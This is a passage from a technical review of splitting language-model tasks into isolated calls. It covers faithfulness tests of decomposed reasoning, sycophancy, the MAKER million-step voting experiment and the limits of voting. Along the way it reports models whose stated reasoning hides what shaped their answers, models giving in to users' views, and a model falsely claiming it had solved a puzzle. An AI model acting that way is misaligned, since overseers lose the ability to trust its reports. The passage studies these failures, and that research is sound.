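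The team could also see from the logs which parts of a decomposition were useful. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, they combined a chain of questions about the trial's arms with a separate question about each paragraph. Accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%, and almost all the gain came from the paragraph questions. A simple keyword search scored 94% on the same task, although it was nearly useless for describing the placebo.

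These are good examples of error localization, but the conditions were favourable. The team always had the correct answers, and most of the improvement came from helping a 2022 model handle long papers. The examples also don't show whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

### Three ways to answer a question

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness directly in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

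The team compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text, with the original question in view. In factored decomposition, a new call with an isolated context answers each subquestion. In one worked example from the team's prompts, the question is which surname the wife of the NBA's record points scorer had before she married:

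1. The decomposing call receives the question and its answer options. It returns three subquestions: who holds the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. The later subquestions have placeholders for the earlier answers.
2. A new call receives only the subquestion about the record and answers "LeBron James".
3. The decomposing call puts his name into the next subquestion, and another new call answers it. This continues until the decomposing call signals that it has enough information.
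4. The recomposition call receives the original question, the options, and the list of subquestions and subanswers, and it picks an option.

Code routes the messages, but the model generates the questions and determines when to stop. This system therefore has narrow contexts but no fixed plan.

### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

The truncation test measures how much of the reasoning the model needs. When the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the factored reasoning contains two subanswers, 1996 and 2004. The researchers remove the second and ask the model for a final answer again. If it still answers "yes", it probably didn't need the missing date. The score is roughly the percentage of truncated versions that change the answer.

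In the corruption test, the model inserts a mistake into one step, regenerates the steps after it, and answers again. The score is the percentage of answers that change. For example, one question was whether Kyosuke Himuro and Boy George were both musicians from the 1980s. The final answer changed from "yes" to "no" after the corrupted step described Boy George as a Conservative politician.

The biased-context test adds something that shouldn't affect the answer. In one version, the user says "I think the correct answer is" and names a wrong option, which would be "no" for the question about the bands. In the other, the correct option in every worked example is A, and the researchers look only at questions for which A is wrong. They checked samples of the reasoning and found no mention of either bias, so any loss of accuracy has a cause that the reasoning leaves out.

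| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change under bias, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| Wrong answer suggested | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Examples always "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

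The fourth row averages the two below it. The second bias hardly affected any of the methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the 2.1-point gain is probably noise. The suggested-answer bias is therefore the informative one, and factored decomposition still loses 9.2 points under it.

Writing subquestions does not by itself protect the model against the suggestion. Decomposition in one context loses 29.1 points, more than chain of thought loses and more than the 16.6 points lost when the model sees worked examples and answers without reasoning. Answering the same kind of subquestions in separate contexts removes about two-thirds of the 29.1-point loss. The pattern is nearly reversed for corruption, where writing subquestions accounts for 19 of the 24 points between chain of thought and factored decomposition, and separate contexts add only 5.

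Factored decomposition sacrifices some accuracy, scoring 4.2 points below chain of thought and lower on all four datasets. It scores only 2.1 points above answering directly after worked examples, and that gain could be due to chance.

### How the bias gets back in

The last two columns differ in their prompts as well as in their use of separate contexts. In the recomposition call, the researchers told the model that the subanswers had been "carefully selected for their correctness" and that it should defer to them on all matters. For the other two methods, they asked only for the most likely answer given the reasoning. A model told to defer will follow a shortened or corrupted list more readily, and it has less reason to follow the user's suggestion. The instruction could therefore explain part of every improvement in the last column. Using the same instruction in the one-context version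 would have been a useful control.

The isolation is also incomplete. The decomposing call still receives the biased question, so it can produce subquestions that favour the suggested option. The recomposition call receives the same question and can ignore subanswers that don't fit that option. Some of the remaining 9.2-point loss presumably comes from these two calls. Showing the suggestion to only one of them at a time would reveal which contributes more.

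A simpler method might work just as well. One call could rewrite the question without the user's opinion, and another could answer the rewritten question with ordinary chain of thought. If that removed as much bias, the benefit would come from hiding the user's opinion, not from asking smaller questions. One of the team's worked examples is close to this, since its only subquestion for "Was Michael Jackson born in the United States?" is the same question again.

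The final answer can depend only loosely on the subanswers, as in a sample that asks when to watch out for vampires. The correct option is that they aren't real. The subanswers state that vampires don't exist according to folklore, that they are active at night, and that the time to watch out is during a new moon. Although "at night" was an option, in the recomposition call the model chose "in dark places", which no subanswer had mentioned, so a supervisor who approved every subanswer would not have predicted the result.

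According to Reppert and colleagues, readers can be sure that written reasoning contributed to an answer if a separate call produced the answer from that reasoning, without other information that would let it solve the task directly. The recomposition call doesn't meet this condition because it receives the whole question, which leaves open what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

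Some subquestions also can't be answered on their own. The model sometimes left out context that the isolated call needed, received no usable answer, and asked the same question again. Finding three pressure cookers of different brands raises the same problem.

Missing context can even look like an improvement. In a further test by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, users described their beliefs before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. The researchers counted how often the model's answer disagreed with the user's view, which should be about half the time if the view has no effect. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers concluded that the rate was probably higher with factored decomposition because it failed to pass the user's views to the isolated calls, not because it was more faithful. The chain-of-thought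 reasoning had openly discussed those views.

### Sensitivity to edits is only a proxy

A model that relies on its reasoning can still give the same answer when that reasoning changes, although the truncation and corruption tests assume it won't. A model that already knows when Paramore formed can reach the right answer from a truncated list, and on a yes-or-no question even a guess will match the original answer about half the time.

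Another problem with corrupting reasoning steps is that a model may detect the mistake. In one chain-of-thought sample, the corrupted step stated that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves. The model then wrote that nothing special happens and kept its original answer. The test counts this as ignored reasoning, but it could equally be error correction.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show that these scores vary widely by task. They changed one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. When they changed only numbers, the rate was still 16 times as high on difficult arithmetic as on school mathematics. A small model trained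 to reason at length passed on fewer errors. So a low score may mean that the task is easy or that the model checks its work.

Question difficulty can't explain the ranking in the 2023 experiment, since all three methods were tested on the same questions, but it does make the absolute scores hard to interpret. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of their corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Even with factored decomposition, the answer changed only a third of the time, so the method responded to about half of those errors at best.

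A high corruption score is evidence of faithfulness, but it also means that a single wrong subanswer often makes the final answer wrong. Instructing the model to defer to the subanswers makes the record a better guide to the result but removes a chance to catch mistakes. A system that needs both faithfulness and robustness has to check the subanswers before the recomposition call uses them.

### Stated reasoning in newer models

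Newer models often produce a long chain of thought before they respond, and many have been trained with reinforcement learning that rewards good results from it. This has made their stated reasoning more informative, but not reliably faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in frontier models on ordinary prompts with no planted hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models that think first were more faithful, but not entirely.

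The experiment in *Lie to Me* is closer to the 2023 bias test. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For a hint that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, the average was 53.9%, but a different automatic classifier put it at 97.3%. The size of any improvement over the 2023 model, whose reasoning apparently never mentioned the user's suggestion, therefore depends heavily on the classifier.

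By a rough keyword count, the models in the same experiment mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but in only 28.6% of their final responses. A controller that logs only the prescribed answer to each subquery and discards the thinking would lose most of these mentions.

Models vary widely in how much their answers depend on their written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models for how often an answer depends on a given step. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, this happened less than 18% of the time on sentiment classification and school mathematics. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the rate was 74–88% on five of six tasks but 24% on medical questions. The low rates may partly reflect easy tasks, since a frontier model hardly needs written steps to classify a review as positive or negative.

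When models give in to user pressure in their answers, they usually do so in their reasoning too. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in models that handle both images and text. The rates of sycophancy in the reasoning and in the final answer differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 points in longer conversations. These similar rates don't prove that the reasoning caused the answer, but they make the reasoning a sensible place to intervene. One way to intervene is to keep the user's opinion out of the calls that produce the reasoning, which also avoids relying on the model to report the opinion's influence.

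But more faithful reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) worked out which earlier steps each step logically needs and measured how much the model relied on anything else. This hidden reliance was consistently higher when the model was uncertain, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

### The closest thing to a repeat

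Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2023 comparison, with its truncation, corruption and bias tests, on reasoning models. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks subquestions one at a time but includes the main question in each prompt, so it doesn't test isolation.

The nearest equivalent, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures accuracy, not faithfulness. Nine models answered 1,433 factual questions without access to any documents, either directly, with the full list of subquestions in one call, or with a separate call for each subquestion. The researchers fixed the decompositions in advance and checked them by hand, so a biased or careless decomposing call could not affect the result. The answer to the last subquestion is the final answer, so the separate-call version also meets Reppert and colleagues'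 condition.

Even checked decompositions can contain small errors. In the example Madhwal and colleagues give, the original question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The last subquestion is which city is northernmost, so its correct answer is a capital, although the original question calls for a country.

Separate calls helped the older and smaller models a great deal. Llama-3.3-70B gained between 1.5 and 22.8 points over direct answers on the six datasets. GPT-5.1, which reasons before it answers, gained 2.4 points on one dataset and lost between 3.0 and 7.8 on the other five. It scored higher on all six when it answered the subquestions in one call instead of separate calls, by about 4 points on average. The average gap was almost the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 points for the 2023 model, and close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks and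 prompts differ too much for an exact comparison, but separate calls still seem to make some strong models less accurate than a single call does, and decomposition no longer brings the accuracy gain that used to make up for this loss.

One reason may be that models don't always reach a correct answer through the steps a person would expect. Madhwal and colleagues found cases where a model answered the whole question correctly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts. In such cases, a factored record accurately shows how the system of separate calls failed, but it reveals little about how the model succeeds when it answers directly.

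The researchers also used decomposition to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. If the direct and decomposed answers disagree, the system replies "I don't know". They scored this method by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as less reliable than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, the score was 0.79 with one call for all the subquestions and 0.75 with separate calls, compared with 0.67 for asking the model whether it was sure. On CRAG, another dataset, asking the model worked better, at 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.65, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways.

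The check used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer when one call handled all the subquestions, and 5.9 times as many when each subquestion had its own call. Separate calls therefore use only slightly more tokens than a single call, but they have no clear benefit for this purpose.

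## A million steps without an error: the MAKER experiment

The questions on which separate calls made GPT-5.1 less accurate needed only a few steps each. The case for small steps is stronger in a very long task, because code can repeat or check each step before a mistake spreads. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used separate model calls for every move and finished without an error.

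### Long answers to a simple puzzle

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so every extra disk roughly doubles the length. Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take 1,048,575.

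Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves in one answer. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles but began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and within the first hundred or so with ten. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, despite having plenty of tokens left.

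*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, got the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle right. At move 23 it moved disk 5 illegally. It then listed 40 more moves and ended with the statement that all the disks had reached the last peg.

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly even if its error rate per move stays constant, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. The shape of the curve therefore can't show how a model reasons, although some researchers treat a sudden collapse as evidence that models follow brittle shortcuts. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, expected genuine algorithmic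 reasoning to get worse gradually. They found abrupt drops across nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Critics of Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had run out of room for such long answers, or that random sampling of tokens had caused the errors. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the errors came too early for the models to have run out of room. To test whether sampling was the cause, they reran DeepSeek-R1 with sampling switched off, and it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with sampling on. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. It reports that four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and that writing it took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answered that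 they wanted to measure reasoning, just as a teacher who sets an exam on integration by hand doesn't want answers from software.

### When the model already has the plan

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, but the models still collapsed at about the same size. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models can work out what to do, since their early moves are right, but make mistakes carrying it out. Their running-total task, which supplied the plan and the necessary facts, supports this view. Models were much more accurate at only looking up numbers or only adding them than at doing both in a chain. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 failed once a single turn held more than about six words. Prompting a model to verify its own answers didn't fully stop its earlier errors from causing new ones, and a majority vote over whole answers only slightly increased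 the length the models could handle.

Splitting the task into single moves isn't enough by itself either. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move per call. A program tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves, but the model had to plan the solution, and every prompt contained the full history. Both models collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same moves from there. Su and colleagues didn't repeat their trials, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

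The result changes when the prompt supplies the strategy and omits the history. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy in every condition and compared three methods: one long answer, repeated restarts from the latest position, and a separate call for each step that received only the current position. Separate calls generally worked best, so isolating each step helps even without voting. But o4-mini's error rate on individual Towers of Hanoi steps still reached 8%, far too high for a million steps in a row.

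### One move per call

MAKER combines isolated calls with a vote on every move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This works for any even number of disks.

A single step then runs as follows:

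1. The code fills in the prompt and sends it to the model several times.
2. Each answer must contain a move and the position that results from it.
3. The code discards any answer that is too long or breaks the required format.
4. It counts identical answers and keeps sampling until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other.
5. It records the winning move and passes the winning position to the next step.

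The code relies on the model to work out the new position from the move and to check that the move is legal, which makes the task harder than it needs to be. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the program did both, and the models still failed.

### The success formula

Let $p$ be the probability that one answer is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case for voting, in which all wrong answers are identical, so the wrong votes are never split. Each vote then goes to the same wrong answer with probability $1-p$.

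Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $j$ wrong votes, it contains $j+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{\,j+k}(1-p)^j$. Now swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and its probability is $p^{\,j}(1-p)^{j+k}$. The second probability is always $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times the first, whatever $j$ is. Since one side eventually wins, the right answer wins with probability

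$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Let $s$ be the number of steps in the whole task and $m$ the number of steps in each call. The system holds $s/m$ votes and has to get all of them right, so the probability of a perfect run is

$$P_{\text{full}}=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s/m}.$$

The ratio inside the brackets stays the same when $m$ is greater than 1. Meyerson and colleagues compare the correct sequence of $m$ steps, which has probability $p^m$, with a single alternative that contains one mistake and has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. Dividing the second probability by the first again gives $\frac{1-p}{p}$.

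For the 20-disk puzzle with $p=0.999$ and $m=1$, a margin of $k=1$ means accepting the first answer. The expected number of wrong moves is then about 1,050, and the chance of a perfect run is about $10^{-456}$. With $k=2$, the expected number of wrong moves falls to about one, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 35%. With $k=3$, that chance is 99.9%. Each extra vote in the margin makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely.

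The formula requires $p$ to be above one half and errors in different votes to be independent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) attaches the same condition to majority voting in general, and its theory does not cover correlated failures.

### What the votes cost

Each vote increases the correct answer's lead by $2p-1$ on average, so reaching a lead of $k$ takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes. If one step costs $c$ to generate, the whole task of $s$ steps costs about $csk/(2p-1)$ when $m=1$.

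The margin needed for a chosen probability of success $t$ is approximately

$$k \approx \frac{\ln\left(s/(-\ln t)\right)}{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. It grows with the logarithm of $s$, so the total cost grows as $s\ln s$. At 99.9% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs only one more vote in the margin. A much less accurate model could also work. With $p=0.9$ and a 95% target, the 20-disk puzzle needs $k=8$. The votes on a step can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to $s$.

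With longer calls, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, $m$. A vote is useful only if the whole sequence matches either the right answer or its main rival, which happens with probability $p^{m-1}$, so the expected cost contains a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$. The table applies the formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with $p=0.999$ and a 95% target. A cost of 1 means generating every step once.

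| Steps per call | Margin needed | Attempts per useful vote | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 2 | about 22,000 | about 44,000 |

The exponential growth rules out very long calls, but at this error rate it is no reason to prefer one step per call to thirty. Thirty steps per call would be about a third cheaper, partly because the margin has to be a whole number. The code would also send the rules and strategy only once every thirty moves, saving input tokens, which the formula doesn't count separately.

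All of this assumes that the model is as accurate on the thirtieth step of a call as on the first. Sinha and colleagues' results make that doubtful for a model that doesn't reason before answering. But Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle only with one move per call, so their experiment doesn't show that one move per call is best.

### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, the team estimated error rates on a random sample of steps, which was easy because the strategy determines the correct answer to each one. The error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased. Small models that don't reason first made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, so paying for a stronger model wasn't worthwhile. Of the models tested, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the team chose the company's gpt-4.1-mini because its service was more dependable over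 millions of calls.

The experiment used $k=3$ and a limit of 750 tokens per answer. MAKER needed at least three answers per step, or more than three million in all, and all 1,048,575 moves were right. The same answers would also have solved the puzzle under a weaker rule, in which the first candidate to reach three votes wins. A single full run is weak evidence about how often the system would succeed, but it contains a million decisions. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

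Step 10,241 took far longer than the rest, with the model needing 18 rounds of voting to settle on moving disk 2. Each position lists a peg's disks from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In the wrong answers, the model treated 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of the competing answers contained this illegal move, which a simple legality check would have rejected, but they gave different resulting positions, so the code counted them as separate candidates. That split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

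The unusual number of votes at this step shows where the model had trouble, and the short answers make its mistake easy to see. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps could make AI systems easier to audit and control, since each call receives little information and can do little. But vote counts measure only disagreement. If the model had made the same mistake every time, the code would have accepted it after three votes, and the step would have looked easy.

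### Discarding suspect answers

The discard rule, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging, assumes that a confused model tends to give long or malformed answers. At step 539,011, for instance, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 and found three legal moves, though the strategy should have left only one. It rechecked the position repeatedly, chose the wrong move, and reached a limit of 2,048 tokens before completing its answer.

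The team had used this higher limit in the first two rounds of voting to see what a stricter one would remove. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. But long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the overall error rate or the margin required.

The larger benefit was fewer shared errors. The team counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have had at most one or two such steps. With the high token limit there were many more, especially when the code tried to repair malformed answers instead of discarding them. A lower limit and strict formatting reduced the number.

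An earlier check did not reveal this problem. When gpt-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues took this as a sign that the errors were independent enough. But at an error rate near one in a thousand, each set of answers would contain only about ten errors, so a modest overlap could easily go unseen.

The format check also requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it catches answers in which the model has lost or duplicated a disk. Some of the benefit may come from this partial correctness check, which other tasks might not offer. Meyerson and colleagues report no full run without the discard rule, so it is unclear whether MAKER would have failed without it.

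### What people supplied

People gave MAKER the strategy and decided what counts as a step, so the model had very little to work out. On every second move the strategy allows only one legal option, and on the others it specifies which disk to move and in which direction. Code that applied these two rules would solve the puzzle without a model.

Meyerson and colleagues reply that they used the puzzle to test whether a system built from language models can carry out a very long series of steps reliably, which is measurable because the answers are known. They supplied the strategy to separate execution from what they call insight, and it is the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one. They answer the objection that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors by arguing that a strict standard exposes rare faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, and that some safety-critical systems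 can't tolerate any errors.

These are good reasons to use the puzzle as a test of execution, but they don't support the broader claim that MAKER solved a problem that "is not solvable by a monolithic single-agent system". A model that is allowed to write code can produce a general solution in one call, so the claim holds only for a model that has to write out every move.

The cost formula has a similar weakness when used to compare the two designs. At the extreme of $m=s$, it describes an impractical system that samples complete million-move solutions until one exact list leads by $k$. A single agent could instead simulate its moves as it goes, detect an illegal one and return to the last valid position. The formula has no term for such correction, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their measure of task accuracy. MAKER's success therefore doesn't establish that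 many small calls are cheaper or more reliable than one agent that checks its own work.

Exact voting also depends on each step having one right answer. Two good summaries of a web page will rarely share the same wording, so they would be counted as votes for different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but this would add another subquery that can go wrong.

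Meyerson and colleagues ran a small test in which the model chose the steps as well as carrying them out. In some calls the model proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it votes on the proposals. This repeats until the parts are small enough to solve. The first candidate to reach a set number of votes wins, whatever its lead. With gpt-4.1-mini, accuracy rose as that number increased, reaching 100% on multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% on two six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a standard method of decomposition, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on tasks where finding the right steps is the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues also ask whether some important problems can't be split this finely, or would cost too much to split.

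According to the MAKER paper, other tasks will probably need better ways to keep errors independent, such as rewording the prompt between votes or using several different models. Voting can't remove a mistake that every sample shares, and an isolated call at the next step can't recover from it.

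## Where single-step queries fail

MAKER's votes worked because no step of the Towers of Hanoi was much harder than the others. Pushkin and Abbé also tested single-step calls on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a few steps are far harder than the rest. Even with voting on every move, o4-mini fails at puzzle sizes that take fewer than 200 moves, whereas MAKER's run took more than a million.

### A short puzzle with a few hard steps

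The board is a single row of $2n+1$ cells, with $n$ red checkers on the left, $n$ blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forwards, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. With one checker on each side, red slides into the gap, blue jumps over it, and red slides again. The shortest solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 moves with 13 checkers on each side.

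The strategy in Pushkin and Abbé's prompts is to avoid three patterns around the empty cell that lead to a dead end. Any legal move that does so is correct. As in MAKER, the model had to return both a move and the resulting board.

On most steps, o4-mini was almost always right. With 12 or more checkers a side, though, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with 15. The usual mistake for o4-mini was to leave out one checker when a red checker joined a long run of red checkers, so a board that should have had 27 cells had 26. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker instead. Both models are transformer networks, which are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, and Pushkin and Abbé connect both mistakes to this weakness.

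The next call starts from the damaged board. It has no earlier board to compare against, and no legal move can put the missing checker back. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

A high average accuracy can hide a single move that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate on 194 of the 195 moves and 30% accurate on the other one. Its average accuracy is 99.5%. If every move had that accuracy, MAKER's voting rule with a margin of three would solve the puzzle more than 99.99% of the time. But the model is usually wrong on the hard move, and if its wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins that vote only 7% of the time. Voting therefore does worse here than accepting the first answer to every move, which would solve the puzzle about 25% of the time.

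### Thirty-two votes on one move

Each step requires choosing a move and writing out the new board. To see which part was the obstacle, Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini on three versions of the task, taking a majority of 32 answers at every step. The model either did both parts, only chose the move, or was given the move and only wrote out the board. Accuracy on the full step was close to accuracy on writing out the board alone. So the model could apply the strategy but couldn't reliably write out the board after a move, and taking more votes wouldn't fix that.

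Code could have updated the board, as in MAKER, but Pushkin and Abbé barred all tools because they wanted to measure what the model can execute by itself. A much smaller change might also have helped. Counting the red and blue checkers, similar to MAKER's check on its disks, would reject a 26-cell board. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's rule for discarding suspect answers would catch systematic errors, but they didn't test a count like this. They suggest giving each checker its own number, but they didn't test that either.

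### Why voting has a floor

The same limit applies to any vote in which the errors share a cause. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, models the shared cause as a hidden factor $S$, which might be a long run of identical checkers. Once $S$ is fixed, the voters are independent and each is right with probability $p(S)$. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes settles at $p(S)$, so the majority ends up right if $p(S)$ is above one half and wrong if it is below. Leaving aside exact ties, the chance of a wrong majority therefore tends to

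$$P\left(p(S)<\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

For example, suppose each voter is right 95% of the time on 90% of boards and 30% of the time on the other 10%. A single voter is wrong on 11.5% of boards. An unlimited number of voters would still be wrong on 10%, because they would get every easy board right and every hard one wrong. If each voter's accuracy on the hard boards were 60% instead, voting would eventually get those right too, though it would need more votes.

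Aksu also calculates how much correlation reduces the value of a large committee. If every pair of voters has correlation $\gamma$, then $n$ voters give a vote share about as stable as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 voters are worth about ten. The formula describes only how much the vote share varies, so it doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is wrong.

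Real models can be much more correlated than that. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept a claim, a mathematical solution, a program or an answer. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one sample. Models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. These are correlations between the underlying scores in a statistical model, so they can't be used directly in Aksu's formula. Under Li and Hai's formula, if voters are each 80% accurate and have a correlation of 0.6, the majority would still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many of them voted.

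These votes don't contradict MAKER's result, because they are judgements on whole items, where a shared misconception is more likely than in moving a disk. But they suggest that resampling one model is a poor way to get independent opinions on a hard question. Mixing models may work better in Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé didn't try this, but they found that different models had trouble with largely different steps.

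### Giving some context back

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy is a method called LEAD, for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition. It uses single-step calls where they agree and longer ones where they don't:

1. The code requests several independent answers for the next move, usually as many as there are checkers a side.
2. If they all agree, the code accepts the move.
3. If they disagree, the code requests rollouts, in which the model writes out the next eight moves and boards in one answer. Some start from the current board and some from the board one move earlier.
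4. A rollout from the earlier board has to reproduce the move already made. If it doesn't, the code samples another.
5. Each rollout casts one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one candidate is three votes ahead.

The model therefore regains a little context from before and after the move. It can notice that a choice leads to a contradiction a few moves later, and it can approach a hard position from an easier one. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when a rollout started there, but every time when the rollout started two moves earlier.

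The table shows the results for o4-mini, with the average number of tokens per attempt on the largest board.

| Method | 11 a side | 12 a side | 13 a side | Tokens, 13 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
| Single steps with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

Single steps generally beat whole answers and repeated restarts here too. The exception was GPT-5.2 on larger boards, where restarts worked better, probably because some of its answers started at an easy position and continued through the hard ones.

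Task length explains little of this. With voting on single steps, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. A steady error rate per move would not produce that pattern, but a few awkward positions that occur only at some sizes would. LEAD solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers a side and 80% with 17. With Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 14 checkers a side, however, LEAD solved 84% and voting solved 100%.

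Despite the method's name, o4-mini benefits more from starting at the earlier board than from looking ahead. Without the rollouts from the earlier board, its success rate fell to 4% with 12 checkers a side and to zero with 13. Without the future moves, the rate was still 32% and 28%, respectively. A single-step call removes the context the model gains by reaching the hard step from the previous one.

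LEAD can also accept a wrong move when all the first answers agree on it. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at 17 a side, and with Qwen at 16, that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70, which made disagreement more likely and sent more moves to the rollouts. At 17 a side the method then used about 43.5 million tokens per puzzle, or roughly 135,000 per move. Although LEAD makes wrong moves rarer, it cannot undo one once the code has accepted it. The rule that rollouts must match the moves already made helps when those moves are right, but after a mistake it forces the model to repeat it.

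### What each handoff loses

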